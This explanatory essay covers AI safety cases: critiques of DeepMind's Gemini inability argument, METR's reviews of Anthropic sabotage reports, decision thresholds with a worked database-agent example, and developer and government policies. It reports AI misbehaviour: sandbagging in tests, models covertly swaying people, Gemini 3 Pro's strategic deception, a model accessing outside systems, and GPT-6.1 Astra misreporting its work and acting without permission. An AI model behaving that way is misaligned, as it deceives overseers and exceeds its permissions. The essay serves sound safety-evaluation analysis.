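The reviewers give a better example only in their appendix. In 2008, the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion because a trader under ordinary oversight had deliberately hidden unauthorised positions. The loss was far above the reviewers' threshold. DeepMind could defend its claim about top human-level stealth by replying that the trader was unusually good at concealment, but it would then need a way to measure how good he was.

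### Three counter-cases

The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases. In each, they argue only that the safety case has not justified its conclusion, not that Gemini will cause severe harm. They drew detailed diagrams of two of the counter-cases but left the diagrams out of the paper, so readers can't check each step.

The first argues that the tests can't establish that Gemini lacks the two abilities. The reviewers point to the narrowness of the awareness tests and to sandbagging, which means doing badly in a test on purpose. Sandbagging requires some situational awareness, so the tests could miss the models they are meant to find. The database agent that recognises tests poses the same problem. The reviewers note that DeepMind did not examine the model's internal workings or use techniques meant to draw out hidden abilities, either of which might help. They also complain in their summary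 that DeepMind offered no "proof" that sandbagging was absent. That seems too much to ask, since evidence that it was unlikely would strengthen the case.

In the same counter-case, the reviewers argue that systems capable of severe harm typically need a failure probability of about 10⁻⁹, which tests alone can't demonstrate. They criticise DeepMind for not setting a risk target, but they don't explain why 10⁻⁹ would suit Gemini. A claim that a model lacks an ability is also more like a claim that software has no critical fault than a claim about its failure probability, so the question is how confident an assessor can be that the ability is missing. The reviewers are right that these tests don't justify much confidence.

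The second counter-case concerns human oversight. DeepMind had not described who would check Gemini's work, how quickly they could intervene or who could shut it down. A model can work faster than a person and produce more than people can review, and many copies can make the same mistake at once. Tired reviewers may come to trust the model too much. In DeepMind's own test of whether models can influence decisions, the models swayed people 35% to 56% of the time without detection.

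This is probably the strongest of the three objections. DeepMind's diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" to support the claim about human oversight, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning in the paper. DeepMind could answer by describing a particular deployment and measuring how well its human supervisors catch problems.

The third counter-case is that tests of a product can't justify its release unless there is also evidence about the organisation behind it. For example, the company might update the model after testing it, or weaken its oversight under commercial pressure. This is a better objection to a release decision than to the claim that Gemini can't scheme, because a poor safety culture doesn't give a model new abilities. It would also apply to many other developers, and the reviewers accept that the gaps they found reflect the state of the field. They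 praise DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and releasing its tests.

### DeepMind's own caveats and later changes

The reviewers list 20 defeaters in the argument and note that DeepMind had already identified ten of them. For instance, DeepMind had acknowledged that a model might have another superhuman skill that lets it do harm without alerting its supervisors, and that companies might save money by supervising AI less closely than they supervise people. It had also acknowledged that the tests might be too specific, that Gemini might be sandbagging, and that the human scores came from very few people.

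DeepMind still expected the safety case to hold in the near future, but the reviewers object that it neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. That criticism is fair, but the rules of Assurance 2.0 put developers who disclose their doubts at a disadvantage. Ten unresolved defeaters leave the top claim unsupported, so DeepMind's case would have failed before any outsider read it. A developer who had not disclosed the same ten doubts would have looked better until somebody else raised them.

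The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for a release decision, although they couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used it for one. The September 2025 version of DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* suggests the safety case had a more modest purpose. The framework describes its misalignment thresholds as exploratory and "intended for illustration only", and doesn't use them to decide which risks are acceptable.

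DeepMind nevertheless relied on the argument two months later. Outside testers had found that its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. DeepMind replied that severe harm was very unlikely because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. The model had solved three of eleven situational awareness tests and one of four stealth tests. The reviewers' doubts about what such results mean for deployment apply to that reply.

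The argument has since gained a more formal role. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness. If a model reaches none of the framework's thresholds, DeepMind will treat its risk as acceptable. If a model reaches the stealth and situational awareness level, DeepMind can still release it after reducing the risk enough or concluding that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. The second option relies on evidence about what a model tends to do, which the reviewers had noted in their first reading was missing from the original safety case.

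This version of the framework came out on 17 April 2026, ten days before the date on the review. The published review can't have caused the change, though DeepMind may already have seen a draft. The review also came too late to affect decisions about Gemini 2.5 Pro, because DeepMind had limited its safety case to the model's immediate successors within four months, and that period had ended about seven months earlier.

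### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has had much better access to the developer whose arguments it reviews. Its first review of this kind was of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which argues that there is a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report on 28 October 2025, with METR's review and an internal one.

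| Review | Subject | Access beyond public documents |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues, April 2026 | Severe harm from Gemini 2.5 Pro | A clarification of the top claim |
| METR, October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted drafts and other materials |
| METR, March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Five redacted passages, a draft internal review and answers to over two dozen questions |
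| METR, May 2026 | Catastrophe from Claude models automating research and development | Further non-public materials |

Anthropic's claim that the risk is very low is easier to defend than DeepMind's "could not" claim. One counterexample is enough to refute "could not", but harm can still occur when a risk is very low. However, Anthropic's claim needs evidence about the size of the risk, which an argument from inability is meant to make unnecessary.

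METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on both redacted and unredacted drafts. A reviewer who sees both can judge whether the redacted passages matter to the argument, which readers of a public report can't do. But METR acknowledged that it had to assume Anthropic gave many of its answers in good faith, and that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review.

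For the Opus 4.6 review, METR (2026) also had its own evidence. It had estimated the length of software tasks that several Claude models could complete, and these estimates informed its view of the models' abilities and tendency to cheat. It also had some preliminary results from unpublished tests. Barrett's team ran no tests of Gemini, so it could question DeepMind's results but not check them.

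Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 report during the review process. METR (2026) published one review of the version dated 11 February and another of a revised text it received on 3 March, each with an appendix on the differences between the two reviews. METR's criticisms may not have caused the revision, since Anthropic had also commissioned an internal review. Publishing both reviews lets readers see how the assessment changed. If METR had published only the second, the record would have omitted any weaknesses that Anthropic had fixed.

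METR did the same in May 2026 for part of Anthropic's February risk report, which argues that there is a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. METR (2026) recommends reading the first review because it covers the report as METR originally received it. A weakness of the updated review is that it anticipated changes Anthropic had not yet made public. METR expected the content of the public report to match those changes, and promised another review if any differences materially affected its opinions.

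Access can also make a reviewer dependent on the developer. METR previously needed companies' approval before publishing certain evaluation reports. In a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report. METR calls this a meaningful improvement but says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

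Barrett and colleagues suggest that a developer publish the structure of its argument, its assumptions and at least some of its evidence. The developer would also say what it had withheld and how the argument depends on it, and show the withheld material to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions. Outsiders could then criticize the reasoning while the reviewers checked the confidential material.

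They would also have to work faster than Barrett's team did. The team thinks closer contact would have let it reject DeepMind's case early and ask for the missing description of the system, instead of spending weeks writing its own. When a safety case is meant to last only four months, a delay of weeks could mean the review arrives after the case has stopped applying.

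## Deciding when the argument is good enough

An assessor who has measured the support for a claim still has to decide whether it is enough. Together, the 40 clean runs and the engineers' report on the access controls give C, the claim that the database agent does not delete records without approval, a probability of 0.98. Most companies would accept that if the worst outcome were a morning spent restoring a mailing list, but a hospital whose database held patients' drug allergies probably wouldn't accept the same evidence.

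### The cost of being wrong

Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so scientists have to decide whether it is strong enough to accept the hypothesis. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of some poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Philosophers now call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk", a term from Carl Hempel.

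Engineering standards already follow Rudner's principle. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, assigns software to one of five levels based on how much harm a failure could do. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, developers at the two lowest levels can argue directly from the code to the high-level requirements. At the three highest, they must also write detailed low-level requirements and use them as an intermediate step in the argument.

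Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses at all. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to the people who will act on it. His example was a batch of polio vaccine, which has to meet a higher standard if doctors will give it to children than if vets will give it to animals. A scientist who doesn't know who will receive the vaccine can't choose the right standard, but can still report the probability that it contains no live virus.

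Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that values enter earlier than Jeffrey allowed. In her main example, an experiment on dioxin, pathologists counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides of rat livers. Someone had to decide what to do with the borderline slides before anyone could calculate a probability. The agent's testers face a similar choice if a merge drops an old phone number. If they count that as a deletion, the run isn't clean. How strict they should be depends partly on how much harm losing a number would do.

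Jeffrey's division of labour still seems right for safety cases, provided the assessors also report their borderline choices. Someone responsible for the consequences can then set the standard openly. If one person both assesses the evidence and sets the standard, and reports only that the evidence is "sufficient", nobody else can tell whether the evidence was strong or the standard was low.

### A threshold for release

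A simple calculation gives the standard a number. Let p be the probability of C, B the benefit of releasing the agent if C is true, and L the loss if C is false. If keeping the agent off the database gains and loses nothing, releasing it is worthwhile on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × L

Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > L / (L + B)

If the loss would be 1,000 times the benefit, the assessor needs a probability of about 0.999. In general, the odds of C must exceed L/B. The prior odds were 1 to 1, and the clean runs and the report on the access controls have a combined likelihood ratio of 4.75 × 9, or about 43, so the odds of C are now about 43 to 1. That evidence justifies releasing the agent if the loss would be less than about 43 times the benefit.

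Developers can also meet the threshold by reducing the loss. Suppose nightly backups would let the company restore most deleted records, cutting the loss from 1,000 times the benefit to 20 times. The threshold would fall from 0.999 to 0.952, and the evidence the company already has would be enough. Backups are probably much cheaper than the tests needed to reach 0.999.

The formula assumes that the only alternative is never to release the agent, but the company could wait. Suppose B is the benefit over a year, and another month of tests would show for certain whether C is true. Releasing the agent now gains only one extra month of use, worth a twelfth of B, while risking the same loss. If the loss is 20 times B, the ratio of loss to gain rises from 20 to 240, and the threshold rises to 0.996. The company should then wait for the tests, even though its evidence passes the simple threshold.

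The threshold also depends on whose losses are counted. If nine-tenths of the loss would fall on customers and the company ignores their share, a ratio of 1,000 becomes 100, and the threshold drops from 0.999 to 0.990, which allows ten times as much doubt. This is a good reason for someone outside the company to set or check the threshold.

British safety law has a condition that the formula lacks. Employers must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, which means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. By that standard, a company whose evidence had passed the threshold would still have to pay for the cheap backups.

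For the worst outcomes, the formula requires a probability that no one can estimate precisely enough. If the loss is a million times the benefit, the required probability is 0.999999, which no expert can reliably distinguish from 0.9999. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the final decision to be a "holistic human assessment" that draws on several kinds of evidence, because conservative calculations of confidence are often too low to justify release.

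### Indefeasibility as a stopping rule

Bloomfield and Rushby ask for an indefeasible justification rather than a number. A justification is indefeasible when no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. Developers stop building the safety case at that point, and assessors stop examining it.

The idea comes from the theory of knowledge. In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that a belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. Suppose an assessor sees clean logs and concludes that the agent is safe, which it is. But the logging program had crashed, and the logs would have been clean whatever the agent did, so the assessor is right only by luck. Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson proposed in 1969 that knowledge requires a justification that no further truth would defeat. The crash is such a truth, so the assessor doesn't know that the agent is safe.

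Lehrer and Paxson had to make an exception for misleading truths. In their example, a man sees Tom Grabit steal a library book. Tom's mother has said that Tom was far away and that his twin brother was in the library, but she is lying and there is no twin. She did say this, and hearing it would shake the witness's confidence, but he knew all along that Tom took the book. Assessors can't use this exception in advance, because they have to investigate a damaging report about the agent to find out whether it is misleading.

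Taken literally, Lehrer and Paxson's condition covers every fact, including those nobody has discovered. Bloomfield and Rushby require only confidence that no credible doubt would change the decision, so whether a doubt matters depends on the threshold. With backups in place, the threshold for the agent is 0.952. If 53% of unsafe agents would recognise the tests, the probability of C falls from 0.98 to 0.93, which would change the decision, so the developers have to deal with the doubt. After better tests, which the assessor thinks only 10% would recognise, the probability is 0.97, so the remaining doubt would not change the decision.

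One objection is that nobody can rule out unknown doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that developers who argue hazard by hazard claim only that they know of no circumstances in which the system is unsafe, which is weaker than claiming that it is safe in all circumstances. They respond by examining the safety case from several directions, using logic, probabilities, defeaters and residual doubts.

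That helps, but a team with little imagination will still run out of doubts soonest. The engineers at CERN had worked on their protection system for more than a decade when four newcomers found ten real risks in it. Before developers stop looking for defeaters, they could give the safety case to reviewers who have never seen it. If those reviewers find a serious defeater, the search ended too early. Otherwise, the developers have some further reason for confidence, because the review could have exposed one.

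### Bounding the doubts that remain

Some doubts cannot be removed. For example, engineers may design a system to survive two faults and have good evidence that two is enough, but a third fault is always possible. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors ignore such residual doubts when checking whether the argument is sound, provided someone shows that each doubt's risk (its likelihood combined with its worst consequences) is below a threshold for concern.

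They sort these risks into four levels. A significant risk exceeds the threshold by itself, so the developers must remove or reduce it. A minor risk is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it. A group of minor risks is manageable if its total stays below the threshold. Negligible risks are so slight that even many of them together don't matter.

People can easily overlook how small doubts add up. Software tools that search code for errors often raise alarms that people must check by hand, and people make mistakes. If each check has a 0.05% chance of missing a critical fault, ten checks add at most 0.5% to the doubt about the system, which might be acceptable. A hundred checks could add 5%, which is more than the 4.8% that the agent's threshold allows for all doubts together.

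Bloomfield and Rushby also derive a limit on the total. They start by separating the case in which every step of the argument really is deductive from the case in which some step isn't:

P(C false) = P(C false | deductive) × P(deductive) + P(C false | not deductive) × P(not deductive)

No probability exceeds 1, so replacing P(deductive) and P(C false | not deductive) with 1 can only make the right side larger or leave it the same:

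P(C false) ≤ P(C false | deductive) + P(not deductive)

If every step is deductive, the conclusion C can be false only if a premise is false, whether that premise is a claim drawn from evidence or the justification for a step. So the doubt about C is at most the sum of the doubts about gaps in the argument, about the evidence and about the justifications.

For the agent, suppose the assessor estimates a 1% chance that the argument doesn't cover every deletion route, a 2% chance that the inspectors approved faulty access controls, and a 0.5% chance that the general account of how such controls work doesn't apply to this database. The total is 3.5%, which is acceptable if there are backups. Without backups, the threshold of 0.999 allows only 0.1%.

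This bound holds only if the list of doubts is complete, so it has the same weakness as the stopping rule. It also shouldn't be used to excuse bad reasoning. Bloomfield and Rushby insist that people investigate any step they suspect is wrong rather than accept the suspicion as residual. They also prefer to record a known gap as an open defeater rather than as an assumption with a small probability, because readers are more likely to notice a defeater.

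### The assessor's final statement

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest headings for the sentencing statement, the document in which an assessor explains the decision. The table shows these headings filled in for a statement about the agent.

| Heading | Entry for the database agent |
|---|---|
| Judgement | Adequately safe to maintain customer records while the access controls and nightly backups are in place |
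| Context and stakes | If C is false, the loss would be about 20 times a year's benefit |
| The system | A language model that can change the database only through its access controls |
| Reasoning | The controls block unapproved deletions, and tests with live orders found none |
| Evidence | Sufficient. The probability of C is 0.97 and the threshold is 0.952 |
| Doubts explored | The agent recognised the first tests. It may have recognised the second set without mentioning it |
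| What would disprove the claim | An unapproved deletion, or a way round the access controls |
| Biases and fallacies | The engineer who made the copied database also vouched for it, so an outsider compared the two |

The assessor can also conclude that the safety case does not support a judgement either way. An assessor who can only answer "safe" or "unsafe" may choose "safe" when evidence is missing. The entry on what would disprove the claim is probably the most useful after release, since it lists the events that should reopen the decision.

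A signature doesn't prove that the signer understood any of this. Barrett and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on decision-makers' understanding, warn that time pressure and AI-written documents can produce a coherent safety case that nobody properly understands. They propose a "Personal Understanding Statement", in which the decision-maker claims to understand the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision, and the reasons for framing the decision that way. For each of these, the decision-maker must show they can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. For example, an assessor could ask the manager responsible for the agent to predict what would happen if someone switched off the access controls. The manager would also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters.

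Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots. They found that working out what people needed to understand changed the system and the safety argument. They devised tests for the decision-maker but haven't tried them on anyone, so we don't know whether people who pass such tests make better decisions.

### Objections to safety cases as such

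Nancy Leveson warned about confirmation bias in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She also complained that most papers on safety cases offered opinions or advice on writing them, and little evidence that safety cases work. Defeaters and counter-cases are meant to counter confirmation bias, but her complaint is still largely true, because hardly anyone has compared a safety case with another way of reviewing the same system.

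In 2017 Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander described "probative blindness", which occurs when safety work gives people more confidence than its findings justify. In Bayesian terms, the work has a likelihood ratio close to 1, but people raise their estimates of safety anyway. Suppose a review board would approve 95% of safe agents and 95% of unsafe ones. Its approval is no evidence that an agent is safe, but a company that has spent six months preparing for the review is likely to become more confident anyway. One precaution is to write down, before any review starts, which findings would stop the release, because if nobody can think of any, the review can't inform the decision.

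Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases have bad effects on what people believe and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risks throughout development. In their view, Greenblatt's criticism applies to "paper safety", in which people write a document to approve a decision they have already made. They think AI developers could end up doing this if they write safety cases only for finished models.

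Greenblatt is right that an argument adds no facts, but someone has to connect the evidence to the decision. If a manager keeps the steps private, nobody else can criticise them. Google DeepMind's reviewers could criticise its assumption about human oversight because the company had published it.

Feakins and colleagues also object to turning safety arguments into fixed standards, because a safety case should fit a particular system and change with it. But this flexibility lets a developer that writes its own argument and chooses its own threshold adjust either one to get the answer it wants. A regulator could set the threshold and leave the argument to the developer.

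### What AI developers and governments require

Twelve AI developers have published safety policies meant to keep risks "at an acceptable level", according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For models that reach a "Critical" threshold, the company must also meet this standard during development. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. This process resembles Jeffrey's division of labour, but the people who want to release the model decide what counts as "sufficiently minimized".

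OpenAI began rewriting these rules in August 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during internal tests. The company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks.

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI went further, proposing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

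A Chinese news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how approval of a training run would work. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the case. If a new problem, such as a security hole, might invalidate the case, the company starts a plan to pause all affected runs.

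The veto is a safeguard because the run has to satisfy the most cautious reviewer. If the reviewers' judgements were averaged, two enthusiasts could outweigh a sceptic. The dissent report may be less effective if managers assign it to someone who has no doubts, since the experiments on devil's advocates found that sincere dissent works better.

The proposal partly answers the complaint that AI safety cases begin only when a model is finished. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the proposal covers only reinforcement learning and leaves out the model's later use inside and outside the company. Feakins and colleagues had criticised this kind of division because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. The newspaper also reports that developers would track whether models recognise tests and set limits that block a run. Such a limit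 would make resolving the doubt about the database agent a formal condition of approval.

OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra that September. The model had been less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the decision. He doubted the training proposal would be enough, but thought it would be far better than existing practice if OpenAI carried it out fully. He also reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a shared standards body by early 2027.

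By 18 November, OpenAI said it was putting safety cases into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists them among the company's new processes and divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release. A model needs a safety review before it advances to the next stage. Reviewers ask whether all the protections together are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access. This process covers more of the model's life than the September proposal, but the company still decides what is sufficient.

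Governments mostly regulate how developers reach that decision. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, but they don't need the state's permission to release a model. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to define what risk they will accept, include a safety margin and proceed only if the model meets their criteria. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company applies both sets of rules. OpenAI (2026) says some of its internal practices go beyond them. In September, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do.

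InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report of 1 December, describes a plan by OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman for shared capability limits. When a model was about to pass a limit, its developer would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate. For the first limit, the proof would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

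The plan doesn't settle who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play. It would base the limits mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without reaching the limit at which its developer would have to prove anything. The perplexity figures OpenAI has published come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them.
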